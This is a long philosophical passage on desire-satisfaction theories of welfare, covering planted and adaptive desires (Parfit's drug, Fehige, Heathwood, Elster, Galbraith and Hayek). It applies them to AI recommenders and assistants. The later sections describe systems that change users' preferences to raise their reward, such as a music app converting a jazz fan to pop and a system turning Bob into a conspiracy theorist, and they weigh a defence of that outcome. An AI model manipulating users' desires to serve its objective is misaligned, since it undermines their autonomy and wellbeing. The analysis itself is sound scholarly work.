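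In its simplest form, the desire theory holds that getting what we want is good in itself for us, and that wanting something that doesn't come about is bad for us (Heathwood 2014, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). Most of its defenders also think that stronger desires count for more. A desire can be satisfied without anyone feeling satisfied. If a woman wants her daughter to be safe, and the daughter is safe, the desire is satisfied even if the mother never finds out.

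Desire theories are attractive because they make a person's own wants the final test of what is good for her, an idea the economist John Harsanyi called "preference autonomy". The main rival is the objective list theory, on which things such as knowledge or being a good parent are good for people whether or not they want them. Someone has to draw up that list, and a person could have much of what is on it while caring about none of it.

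### From satisfied desires to planted ones

The argument for planting desires has three premises:

1. Each satisfied desire adds to a person's welfare.
2. Someone can give her a new desire that is already satisfied or costs little to satisfy.
3. The change doesn't cost her more satisfaction elsewhere than it adds.

In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) retells an example by the philosopher Christoph Fehige. Suppose we give Kate a pill that makes her want the tree closest to Sydney Opera House to be red, and we paint that tree red. If having a satisfied desire makes a person better off, it follows that giving Kate this desire makes her better off. Fehige asks whether we have really done her a favour.

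Planting a desire may be enough to satisfy it. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, imagines Gertrude, who at 80 forms a desire to live past 70. The desire is satisfied as soon as she has it. She then forms desires to live past 65, 60 and 55. If each satisfied desire adds to her welfare, her life has improved four times without anything else happening to her.

The premise that each satisfied desire adds to welfare is the most open to doubt. Hemmerich separates it from the much weaker claim that a person who has a desire is better off if it is satisfied than if it is frustrated. The weaker claim explains why we should give a thirsty man water, but it leaves open whether we should make people thirsty so that they can enjoy drinking.

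Brian Barry used a similar distinction in 1989 to answer an objection from John Rawls. Rawls had said that people who accept a desire-based theory must be ready to abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever doing so promises greater overall satisfaction. Barry replied that a desire theorist can be in favour of "making desires satisfied" but neutral about "making satisfied desires".

Dietz finds several reasons to agree with Barry. We usually try to make the world fit our desires, so changing our desires to fit the world can look like cheating. Dietz also draws on Connie Rosati's idea that what is good for someone must suit her. A woman who has come to care about something through hypnosis or indoctrination matches what she now gets only because, in Rosati's words, "she has been made to fit".

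But Dietz also finds reasons to think that new satisfied desires can make someone better off. Introducing a friend to a hobby she will come to love seems to benefit her, although she had no desire for it before. And if new satisfied desires never add anything, it is hard to explain why an early death is bad for a carefree teenager who has no significant desires about her distant future.

### Parfit's addictive drug

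The best-known case against planting comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines telling you that he is about to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you'll wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give you ample supplies, so you can always satisfy it at once. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you'll spend the rest of each day as you do now.

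You would probably rather not become an addict, and you might always regret having become one. But these preferences may be fairly weak, because the addiction's only drawbacks are the nuisance of carrying supplies and perhaps a dislike of being addicted to anything. Suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 10, and your wish to be cured has a strength of 2 and counts again each day. After a year, the drug has added 3,650 units of satisfaction and 730 of frustration.

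Parfit calls a theory *summative* if it gives each satisfied desire a positive number and each unsatisfied desire a negative number, based on the desire's strength, and adds up the numbers. On a summative theory, the injection has made your life better. Parfit finds this implausible, and thinks you can agree with him without believing that only pleasure matters.

Parfit shows that we can't repair the theory by ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain strongly wants the pain to stop, and would also prefer not to have that desire, since she wouldn't have it if she weren't in pain. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that great pain can't be bad for her.

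Parfit instead favors *global* theories, which count only a person's preferences about her whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction. A global theory counts this preference but not the daily cravings, because you already took the cravings into account when you considered what life as an addict would be like.

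He supports this with a choice between a fifty-year life that is superb throughout and a life that goes on indefinitely but is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we simply add up satisfactions, the longer life must eventually have the higher total. Parfit doesn't believe the longer life would be better, and he thinks he would globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he led.

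Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, defends addition here. A life that lasts twice as long as the superb life and is 95% as good each year seems better than the superb life. We can repeat the comparison, doubling the length and losing 5% of the quality each time, until we arrive at the drab life. If each life is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first. After about 90 doublings, each year would be a hundredth as good as it was at the start, and the life would last more than 10<sup>28</sup> years. Heathwood suggests that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about numbers this large. His defence helps less with Parfit's drug, because the satisfied desires for the drug outweigh your other preferences within an ordinary lifetime.

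### How the method of counting decides the matter

Hemmerich describes four ways to calculate a person's welfare from her desires. Suppose someone has five equally strong desires, and three of them are satisfied. We could give her ten trivial desires that are already satisfied, like Gertrude's, or a pill that removes the two unsatisfied ones. In the formulas below, $d$ is the strength of a desire, and $s$ is 1 if it is satisfied and 0 if it isn't.

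| What counts | Formula | At the start | After adding ten satisfied desires | After removing two unsatisfied desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction | $\sum d s$ | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Share satisfied | $\sum d s / \sum d$ | 60% | 87% | 100% |
| Satisfaction minus frustration | $\sum d s - \sum d(1-s)$ | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Frustration only | $-\sum d(1-s)$ | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The ten trivial desires improve her life on every method except the one that counts only frustration. Parfit's summative theories subtract frustration from satisfaction, so they favour planting as strongly as the simple total does. Measuring the share of desires satisfied also favours planting, because adding satisfied desires raises the share unless it is already 100%.

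Removing her unsatisfied desires instead leaves total satisfaction unchanged but improves her score by every other measure. This includes the measure by which planting desires has no benefit, and by that measure a person with no desires left would score as well as anyone could.

### Fehige, Singer and the debit view

*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige, 1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and not having the preference at all are equally good. Fehige calls this view *antifrustrationism*. On this view, if a pill makes Kate want a tree to be red, and the tree is red, she gains nothing, because without the pill she would have had no such wish to leave unsatisfied.

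Peter Singer has tentatively defended a similar view, comparing preferences to entries in a ledger. An unsatisfied preference is a debit, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. This explains why we should satisfy people's existing preferences, but it gives us no reason to create new ones. The comparison also fits Parfit's drug well, since each morning brings a new desire, which counts as a debit, and the means to satisfy it.

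One objection is that the view is extremely pessimistic. If satisfying a desire only removes the harm of its being unsatisfied, a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better for the person than never having been born, and a life with even one weak unsatisfied desire is worse. Fehige accepts this. Singer has suggested avoiding it by allowing each life a certain amount of frustration before its welfare falls below zero, but according to Hemmerich, Singer concedes that this allowance seems ad hoc.

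Another objection concerns people who have lost their desires. Hemmerich describes Anna, who is severely depressed and wants only to lie in bed all day, which she does. She has no frustrated desires, so her welfare is as high as it could be according to both antifrustrationism and the share method. Total satisfaction and satisfaction minus frustration both give her a low positive score, which seems closer to the truth.

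Hemmerich's third case is Beth, a prisoner who strongly wants to be free. She could try to escape through a tunnel, which would probably work, or take a pill that permanently removes her desire for freedom. Suppose the desire has a strength of 10 and the tunnel works nine times out of ten. If only frustration counts, the tunnel scores −1 on average and the pill scores 0, so she should take the pill. If we subtract frustration from satisfaction, the tunnel scores 9 − 1 = 8 and the pill still scores 0, so she should try the tunnel. Antifrustrationism would recommend the pill unless the tunnel were certain to work.

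Antifrustrationism also fails to protect the jazz listener. It blocks the argument for giving her extra desires, but not the argument for replacing her desires with ones that are easier to satisfy. The music app would replace her desire for jazz, which it often disappoints, with a desire for pop, which it usually satisfies. Over ten sessions, it would disappoint her six times if it served her jazz and five times if it converted her to pop. If she wants to enjoy each session, then every session either satisfies or frustrates her, so the plan with the fewest frustrations is also the one with the most satisfactions.

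### Desires that change over a life

The philosopher Richard Brandt raised a more general difficulty in 1979. People's desires change, so anyone planning to satisfy a person's desires over her whole life has to decide which ones to count. In one of his examples, a six-year-old decides he wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. If he no longer cares for roller coasters at 50, hardly anyone would think he should ride one because he wanted to as a boy. Brandt concluded that maximising desire satisfaction over a lifetime was not a coherent aim, and thought we should aim at happiness instead. Planting desires makes the difficulty worse because the plan itself determines which desires there will be.

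A desire theory could count only what the person wants now. Dietz notes that several philosophers have formulated the theory roughly this way, including Brandt in earlier work. On this version, the pill wouldn't benefit Kate, because she doesn't yet care about the tree. But by the same reasoning, saving money wouldn't benefit a young woman who doesn't yet care about her old age. The verdict on Kate would also reverse once the pill took effect, although no fact about her life as a whole would have changed.

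Another option is to judge every possible life by the desires the person actually has. Parfit illustrates the problem with a choice between staying at home to read *King Lear* and going to a party. He would be glad of whichever he chose, so if only his actual preferences counted, whichever he chose would have been better. Heathwood adds the case of someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if she did. By her actual desires, her usual dull meal is better for her, which is hard to believe.

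Parfit, Heathwood and Krister Bykvist all judge each life by the preferences the person would have while leading it. Bykvist's 2006 article *Prudence for Changing Selves* considers someone who would prefer to be single if he married and to be married if he stayed single. Bykvist argues that a person should choose based on how he would feel about each life while living it, and that how he would feel about a life he never led is irrelevant. As Heathwood notes, Bykvist counts global preferences instead of adding up all desires. This approach gives a sensible answer to Brandt's problem, but it also makes the listener's present dislike of pop irrelevant to whether life as a pop fan would be good for her.

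Dietz looks for a theory that agrees with Barry but avoids these problems. In his test case, someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis doesn't benefit her, it seems that buying her the book afterwards does, and that a bystander who knows about the plan to hypnotise her could benefit her by ordering the book in advance. So the theory has to count the new desire when assessing the bystander's act but not when assessing the hypnotist's.

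Dietz constructs a theory with this result, in which a desire counts from someone's point of view only if its existence doesn't depend on what that person is about to do. On this theory, the hypnotized woman's welfare has no single level. Before the hypnosis, the bystander can truthfully say that the hypnotist is benefiting her, even though the hypnotist can truthfully deny it. Afterwards, even the hypnotist would be right to say that the hypnosis benefited her. Dietz thinks these drawbacks are serious, and every alternative he examines has drawbacks too.

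### Accepting the conclusion

Heathwood accepts that planting desires can benefit people, and argues that Parfit's drug seems bad only because Parfit describes a case that may be impossible. In that case, you strongly want the injection, know when it is happening, and still want it while it happens, yet you get no pleasure from it. But Parfit also holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, which implies that the injection would be pleasant.

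Heathwood also objects to the word "addiction", which normally implies distress or harm. If the addiction involves neither, he thinks Parfit has done much the same to you as a friend who introduces you to a harmless food that you come to crave and can have every day. Many people want coffee each morning and get it, and few of them think their lives would be better without the desire.

One difference remains, which is that you don't want to be dependent on the drug. Heathwood compares this to the case of someone whose religious upbringing has left her with an aversion to innocent pleasures. It might be best for her to lose the aversion, but if she can't, she may do better to enjoy the pleasures and put up with her weaker desire not to have them.

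Someone could reply that the morning craving is a bare compulsion, which makes you take the injection even though it doesn't appeal to you. But Heathwood, as Hemmerich explains, counts only desires for things that genuinely attract the person, so satisfying a bare compulsion wouldn't add to your welfare. If the injection does attract you, it is like coffee.

Gertrude's desires test this defence in a different way because, according to Hemmerich, she merely has the desire to have lived past 70 and feels no gratitude or gladness that she has. The coffee example is surely persuasive partly because people enjoy coffee, whereas Gertrude enjoys nothing. Heathwood might deny that this is possible, since *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* defines pleasure as the subjective satisfaction of desire. If Gertrude genuinely wants to have lived past 70 and is aware that she has, she should be pleased.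 Hemmerich replies that we can desire something without any particular emotion, as when we want to sleep. The dispute is therefore about whether a person can knowingly get what attracts her and feel nothing.

Hemmerich also thinks the conclusion is harder to accept when it applies to oneself. It may be easy to admit that counting blades of grass is good for an eccentric who loves doing it, but it is stranger to be told that you would be better off today if you came to desire that 396 + 575 equal 971.

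Heathwood's own hardest case is the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city that doesn't appeal to you, where you would have friends you don't want to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. A pill would gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life, which was good but had some disappointments. You would satisfy far more of your desires in the new life than in the old one.

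Heathwood says the new life would be better for him, but that he wouldn't even consider taking it. He doesn't think refusing would be irrational, because he agrees with Parfit that a rational person need not always aim at what is best for herself. He leaves open what would make the refusal rational.

Dale Dorsey imagines an athlete who can keep pursuing Olympic-level success, with mixed results, or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he could easily achieve. Dorsey grants that the pill would raise the athlete's welfare but denies that he has a self-interested reason to take it, because such reasons depend on what he wants apart from the choice's effects on his desires. Dietz objects that if contentment with shuffleboard would be a "terrible tragedy", as Dorsey puts it, then the pill seems to make the athlete's life worse, rather than making it better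 without giving him a reason to take it.

Dietz suggests that we may have reasons unrelated to welfare for leaving desires alone, such as being true to ourselves or respecting another person's autonomy. A desire theorist can therefore say that converting the jazz listener benefits her but is still wrong. However, Dietz concedes that a large enough gain in welfare would outweigh these reasons.

### Planting a preference for the new life

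Global theories seemed to give the right answer about Parfit's drug only because Parfit assumed that you would go on regretting the addiction. Suppose the drug also made you glad to be an addict. Before the injection you would prefer your present life, and afterwards you would prefer life as an addict. These two global preferences conflict, whereas in the original case they agreed.

Parfit's discussion of *King Lear* indicates how to settle such conflicts. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, staying at home gives him the better evening. By the same rule, if you would prefer your present life with a strength of 4 while leading it, and would prefer the addicted life on the improved drug with a strength of 9 while leading that, the addicted life is better for you. A planter can therefore satisfy a global theory by planting one more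 preference, if it is strong enough.

Measures of life satisfaction may have the same weakness. An essay from the Happier Lives Institute argues that theories equating welfare with life satisfaction agree in practice with Parfit's global theory. If so, they would count a thoroughly successful planting of desires as an improvement, since the person would sincerely report that her life as a whole was going well.

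Global theories don't rule out trivial desires either. Gertrude's desire to live past 70 is about her whole life, so it is global, and she benefits from forming it if satisfied global desires add to welfare. Heathwood doubts that the line between global and other desires is clear even in Parfit's original case. An injection on a particular morning is also part of your life, and you can consider it as a whole when you want it. If so, the craving is a global desire too, and a global theory has to count it.

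The global theorist could refuse to count planted preferences, which would make a preference's origin matter as well as its content. Or she could say that being manipulated is bad for people whatever they come to prefer. Parfit includes manipulation among the bad things that might appear on an objective list. This second answer would condemn the improved drug, but only by relying on a list of goods and evils, which desire theories were supposed to make unnecessary.

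## Does it matter where a desire came from?

A desire theorist who dislikes Parfit's drug could refuse to count the cravings because of how they arose. She could also deny, for the same reason, that the converted jazz listener gains anything from her new pleasure in pop. But it is hard to find a rule that excludes planted desires without excluding ordinary ones, since most ordinary desires also come from outside the person.

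### The fox and the grapes

Much of the debate concerns adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have. The standard example, from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the old fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. If all that matters is satisfying wants, keeping the grapes from him does no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. In the title chapter, Elster asks why want satisfaction should be the standard for social choices when the available options may already have shaped what people want.

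In a preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton identifies two of Elster's objections to the utilitarian aim of satisfying people's wants. One is that if wants adapted completely, anything we did would satisfy them, so the aim would give us no guidance. A music app that could make people love whatever it played would have no reason to choose one song over another. The other objection is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them. That is easy to believe if he is hungry and would still have enjoyed them, but less obvious if he has really lost his taste for grapes.

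Holton also points out that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration, because the fox comes to believe something false about the grapes. He could have stopped wanting them without making that mistake, just as the converted jazz listener's tastes changed without any false belief.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry about people who adapt to deprivation. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, such people can have higher subjective well-being than their circumstances warrant. If we went by their preferences, we might see no reason to improve their lives, so Sen and Nussbaum would judge people's lives by an objective list of what they are able to do and be.

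Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought abuse was painful and bad, but something women have to put up with. Hugh Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, replies that Vasanti's preferences haven't adapted at all, because she hates the abuse and has resigned herself to it. If he is right, her lack of protest isn't contentment, and even a simple desire theory implies that her life is going badly, because she wants the abuse to stop and it doesn't. This reply doesn't help with people whose desires really have changed. For them, a desire theorist needs a way to decide which desires count.

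### Would the desire survive full information?

The simplest filter counts only the desires a person would still have if she knew all the relevant facts. It deals well with ordinary mistakes, such as wanting to buy a house without knowing that it floods every winter. It also excludes the listener's desire for the fake jazz rarity. Jennifer Hawkins (2008) explains in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that desire theorists want a filter that is neutral about values, because they want each person's good to depend on her own point of view. An information filter seems to meet this requirement, since it corrects only factual mistakes.

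Hawkins argues that bad judgements about one's own life often involve more than missing facts. One of her examples comes from Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*. Quoyle, whose family made him feel like an outcast, marries Petal Bear and keeps adoring her even though she steals from him, insults him and disappears for weeks with other men. When she dies in a car crash while leaving him for good, he can't stop mourning her. He knows exactly what she was doing, so more information about her would be unlikely to help him.

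Celie, in Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, has a husband who beats her and tells her for years that she is stupid and ugly. She desperately wants the beatings to stop, but Hawkins thinks she probably rates her life as much better than readers do, because she expects so little for someone like herself. Her low expectations rest partly on a false belief about her own abilities, which information might correct. They also depend on what she values and thinks acceptable, and facts alone may not change those.

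A well-made planted desire would pass the filter too, as the converted listener's taste for pop can survive her learning what the app did. If her earlier self had the same information, the two selves might agree on every fact, including how many enjoyable evenings each kind of music would bring, and each might still prefer her own kind. In Peter Railton's version of the filter, which Hawkins mentions, the test is what a fully informed person would want for her actual self as she is now. For the listener, this test could give opposite answers before and after her conversion.

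### Can endorsement be planted too?

The philosopher L. W. Sumner's theory concerns happiness rather than desire, but it faces the same problem. He holds that a person's life goes well only if she is satisfied with it, and that her satisfaction counts only if it is informed and autonomous. The best argument for requiring autonomy is that we defer to people's judgements about their own lives out of respect for their point of view. If someone else has drilled a judgement into her, deferring to it may mean deferring to that person's point of view instead of hers.

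In a well-known account, Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's preferences and to accept or change them in light of higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. A reluctant smoker, for example, wants a cigarette but would prefer not to want one. On this account, the listener's taste for pop would be autonomous if she could reflect on it and were glad to have it.

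Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, uses a case from Marilyn Friedman to show a problem with judging autonomy by higher-order preferences. A woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If her higher-order preferences determined whether she was autonomous, suppressing her reluctance would make her more autonomous. Friedman thinks the reverse is more plausible, because the reluctance seems to be the woman's own and the wish to be obedient looks like the result of brainwashing.

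A planter could do the same thing deliberately, as with the version of Parfit's drug that also makes you glad to be an addict. Asking whether you endorse being glad wouldn't help, because the planter could arrange that endorsement too.

Sumner has a partial answer, since his version of autonomy looks at how people came to hold their values and not just at whether they endorse them. Hawkins replies that Sumner focuses on the social origins of values and overlooks attitudes with deeper psychological roots, which can be just as bad for a person. Quoyle's self-loathing seems to be one of these. Hawkins concludes that subjective theories of welfare may have to give up, or at least modify, the idea that the individual's own perspective is authoritative.

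### Excluding hidden influence

Another filter excludes desires that were produced by manipulation. It would exclude a planted desire even if the person's sincere endorsement of it was planted too, because the filter depends on how the desire arose. The theorist then has to say which histories count as manipulation.

Colburn's answer is *covert influence*, which is influence that could explain a person's preference only while it stays hidden from her. In an example he borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and people leave their seats wanting some. They would say they want it because it is delicious, but the real explanation is the hidden images. If they found out, they might disown the craving or find their own reasons for keeping it. Either way, the images alone would no longer explain a preference they sincerely held.

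The fox fits this account as well. He couldn't keep believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because he couldn't reach them.

An advantage of this filter is that it doesn't exclude every desire with an unconscious or outside cause. Colburn imagines a gifted geneticist and pianist who devotes herself to curing cancer without ever consciously weighing it against a career in music. She could learn why she made that choice and still stand by it, so her commitment doesn't depend on her being unaware of its cause. Hunger passes the test for the same reason.

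But the converted jazz listener's taste may also pass this test, because it need not depend on her ignorance of how it was formed. An app could even publish its methods, and its listeners' new tastes would still pass if they kept them after finding out. Colburn could reply that deciding for oneself requires freedom from covert influence, but that he leaves open whether such freedom is enough. He would then need a further condition to exclude steering that people know about.

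In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Donald Bruckner (2011) argues that Colburn has not shown anything wrong even with covertly formed preferences. He suspects Colburn of confusing the cause of a preference with its justification. Hidden images may have caused someone's desire for ice cream, but the taste can still be a good reason to eat it. Bruckner also distinguishes the cause of a preference from what sustains it. Someone might take up chess to impress a classmate and still be playing at 60 because she loves the game.

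### Galbraith, Hayek and wants that producers create

Two economists had a similar argument half a century earlier. John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, criticised the idea that rich societies must keep producing more because people urgently want more. He objected that producers create many of these wants through advertising and salesmanship. A later edition put total advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion. Galbraith added that people also come to want what they see their neighbours buying.

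Galbraith imagines a man who wakes each morning to find that demons have given him a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots, or orange squash. If the demons come on their own, we have every reason to help him find the goods. But if he cultivated them himself, and each purchase stirs them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith also describes a man who collects money for more hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking people down with his car to keep the beds full.

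Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied that hardly any of our wants would arise without other people. The innate ones are probably limited to food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, and Hayek would not have come to enjoy Jane Austen's novels by himself. Schools try to give children a taste for literature. He argued that if a want were unimportant because someone else had created it, all of human culture would be unimportant.

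Hayek's reply refutes the claim that learned wants matter less. Galbraith comes close to that claim when he argues that wants can't be very urgent if advertising can create them. The reply also defeats any history filter that counts only the desires a person would have had on her own, since such a filter would exclude the love of music along with the craving for a new detergent.

Galbraith's narrower point still holds. He accepts that a society can have good reason to satisfy wants with bizarre or even immoral origins, but he rejects using the satisfaction of a want to justify the process that created it. The people the doctor runs over do need treatment, but he can't defend his driving by pointing out how many patients he treats. Similarly, the fact that the music app now pleases its listener 90% of the time doesn't justify converting her. This is close to Barry's distinction between making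 desires satisfied and making satisfied desires.

The same point applies to Hayek's schools. A teacher can't justify teaching Austen solely by saying that her pupils will then want novels and get them. She could say instead that reading enriches their lives. This is a good defence, but an awkward one for a desire theorist, because it seems to treat reading as good for people whether or not they want it.

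Hayek also conceded that if a producer could determine what consumers wanted, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He thought no producer could do this, because producers compete, consumers choose among their offers, and people learn from one another's example. An app that chose everything a listener heard, and adjusted its choices to her responses, would come closer to the case he ruled out, especially if her friends used the same app. The evidence from deployed recommenders doesn't show that any of them has that much control.

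### Choosing to want less

In 2009, Bruckner defended many of the adaptive preferences that other philosophers had dismissed as irrational. On his test, which Breakey discusses, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. She need not have acquired the preference autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it.

Breakey's example of Amy supports this. Her parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. As an adult, she is free of them and loves the game. Forbidding her to play would be a loss to her, so ignoring her desire because of its history would be a mistake. Galbraith's narrower point still applies to her parents, who can't use her present enjoyment to excuse how they treated her. A theorist can therefore give weight to a planted desire once a person has it, without treating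 its satisfaction as a reason to plant it. Dietz's theory treats the hypnotised woman's desire for a book in this way.

Bruckner's test faces a problem if a person's endorsement of a preference was itself planted. In his 2011 reply to Colburn, he says that if he were revising his defence, he would be more explicit that people must reflect on how a preference arose as well as on what it is for. This makes the test harder to pass, because the jazz listener might be happy with her taste for pop but resent the app for giving it to her. If the app shaped her views thoroughly enough, it could also make her approve of how she got the taste, so the revised test reduces the problem without removing it.

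Breakey makes a more positive case for adapting, which he takes from the Stoics and Epicureans of ancient Greece and Rome. In what he calls *Hellenistic adaptation*, a person gives up a desire because having it makes her less happy. A desire she can't fulfil is likely to disappoint her, and she may worry about it because the outcome is beyond her control. Wanting something can also be unpleasant in itself, and pursuing it takes time and effort from her other aims. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus added that anyone who can give or withhold what we want has power over us, so giving up a desire can make us freer.

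On Breakey's view, the fox's mistake is to change his opinion of the grapes. Someone who adapts in the Hellenistic way concludes only that she is better off not wanting them. Similarly, a woman in a society that keeps women out of work may reasonably stop wanting a career, but she would be making the fox's mistake if she decided that a career would be wrong for her daughters whatever their opportunities. Breakey therefore thinks that adapted preferences should guide how we treat the people who have them, but not how we distribute opportunities to others.

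Adapting can also go wrong when people misjudge their options. Epictetus describes girls of 14 who see that men value them only for pleasure and begin to place all their hopes in adorning themselves. Breakey suggests they may not know of other ways to be happy, or how short-lived this kind of happiness is. He doesn't expect people to endorse such preferences once they are better informed.

### Wanting less when someone else gains

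Suppose two listeners have given up jazz and now enjoy pop equally. One decided to change because good jazz was hard to find. The other changed because her app, which had little jazz, kept playing her pop. If they go on to have the same desires and satisfactions, a desire theorist needs to explain why we should feel differently about them.

The technique doesn't explain the difference between the two listeners, since the app could have used the same five sessions of pop on both, even though only one had asked for it. Colburn notes that someone who had failed to change her own character might ask an expert in covert methods to do it for her. She wouldn't see how the methods worked, but she would have decided to use them.

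Whether a person changed her own desires isn't decisive either. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, David Zimmerman (2003) argues that people can compromise their own autonomy through sour grapes or by deliberately resigning themselves to oppression. A prisoner may choose to train herself to stop wanting freedom, but only because someone else left her with such poor choices.

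It also matters whose interests guide the change. A Stoic gives up a desire when she judges that it does her more harm than good, and she can reconsider if her circumstances improve. The app changes its listener's taste when that increases its reward, whether or not she would think the change worthwhile. The app may also control the shortage she is adapting to. If the company could afford more jazz but finds it cheaper to change her taste, she is more like the doctor's patients than like someone making the best of bad luck.

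The two changes can also affect her independence differently. Epictetus wanted people to stop depending on what others could withhold. A listener who learns to want exactly what one company supplies becomes more dependent on that company, and her contentment may end if it raises the price or drops the music.

These differences give the steered listener good grounds for complaint, but it is harder to show that she is worse off. If she wants to shape her own tastes, a desire theorist can say that the app makes her worse off by frustrating that desire. But enough satisfaction from pop could outweigh the frustration, and the app might also weaken the desire. To argue that she is worse off without relying on that desire, the theorist would have to treat shaping one's own tastes as an objective good.

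## What can be said in favour of the moment-by-moment objective?

The real-time reward objective doesn't require a rule for which of a person's desires count. Anyone who wants to discount planted desires needs such a rule, and every one considered so far has awkward results. An agent following the real-time objective also never holds a person to a wish she has given up. The obvious alternative, scoring everything by the preferences she started with, can go badly wrong.

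### The poet and the cook

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit that favours the moment-by-moment objective. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He hasn't pursued it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. An assistant that goes by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates each step at −10 once he is a poet. An assistant that maximises real-time reward takes those ratings into account and leaves him alone.

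In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this to happen even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile, and he asks whether the old desire gives him any reason to write poems now.

Another of his examples makes it hard to answer yes. He imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice, paying regularly into a fund, and then losing interest in the city. If all his desires count equally, whenever he has them, those fifty years might outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. He would then have to go on paying for something he will never care about again.

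A real-time agent would let him stop. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a theory of welfare that fits this well, on which a person benefits from a satisfied desire only while she still has the desire, has what she wanted and knows she has it. Bykvist applies the same idea to whole lives when he advises judging each life by how one would feel while leading it.

Some desires don't fit this pattern. If Parfit wants to swim when the moon rises, he probably wants this only if he'll still feel like it then. But he also imagines meeting a stranger on a train and strongly wanting her to succeed, knowing he'll soon forget her. He wants her to succeed even if he has forgotten her by then. The real-time objective treats every desire like the wish to swim, which suits most tastes in music. It suits Alice less well, because when she asked her assistant to refuse later requests for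 unhealthy food, she meant that instruction to hold even after her resolve weakened. And Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's argument that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about.

Scoring by initial preferences can also stop people from changing. In the cooking game, a player who enjoys only delivering soup might drop an onion in the pot as she crosses the kitchen, because it takes little effort and helps the score. She would then like onions more, and might want to spend her time on them. Carroll and colleagues point out that a robot scored by her initial preferences would block her from ever touching the onion. A robot scored by her current preferences would have no incentive to preserve a taste just because it came first.

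An agent following the moment-by-moment objective may still have reason to protect a taste that is easy to satisfy. If a pop fan began drifting towards rare jazz, the music app would gain by discouraging the change. So although the objective doesn't require preferences to stay fixed, an agent following it may try to keep the easily satisfied ones from changing.

Derek's case is also weaker support for prioritising the present self than it first seems. At the start, Derek wants to be a poet, and the assistant holds back because of how he would feel later. Carroll and colleagues find that an assistant concerned only with the current step would push him into poetry. A far-sighted agent protects Derek because it gives weight to his future self, and the same weighting works against Bob.

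### A defence of what happens to Bob

The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist because his later approval more than makes up for one very bad step. A defender of the real-time objective can accept this. If the numbers are right, Bob gains more than he loses, and we accept similar trades elsewhere, such as an hour at the dentist for years without toothache. The defender can add that we shouldn't dismiss the later Bob's satisfaction just because he wants different things. That would favour the earlier Bob for having come first, which is the mistake that ruins Derek's life.

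But the dentist's patient has the same values before and after. Parfit discusses a harder case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, about a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If the young man thinks those future values are worthless, Parfit finds it clearly irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present ones. People can also get worse at judging, and Parfit observes that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. By this reasoning, Bob needn't count the enthusiasm of a self he regards as corrupted.

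The defender could reply that the AI system isn't Bob and shouldn't take sides between his selves. Parfit considers a similar doubt, about whether it is arrogant to assume that one's present values are the right ones. He thinks that if this doubt justifies giving equal weight to one's own past and future values, it also justifies giving equal weight to the values of everyone else who is as likely to be right. A system that was neutral between Bob's selves for this reason would also have to be neutral between Bob and other people.

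### Adding up and comparing

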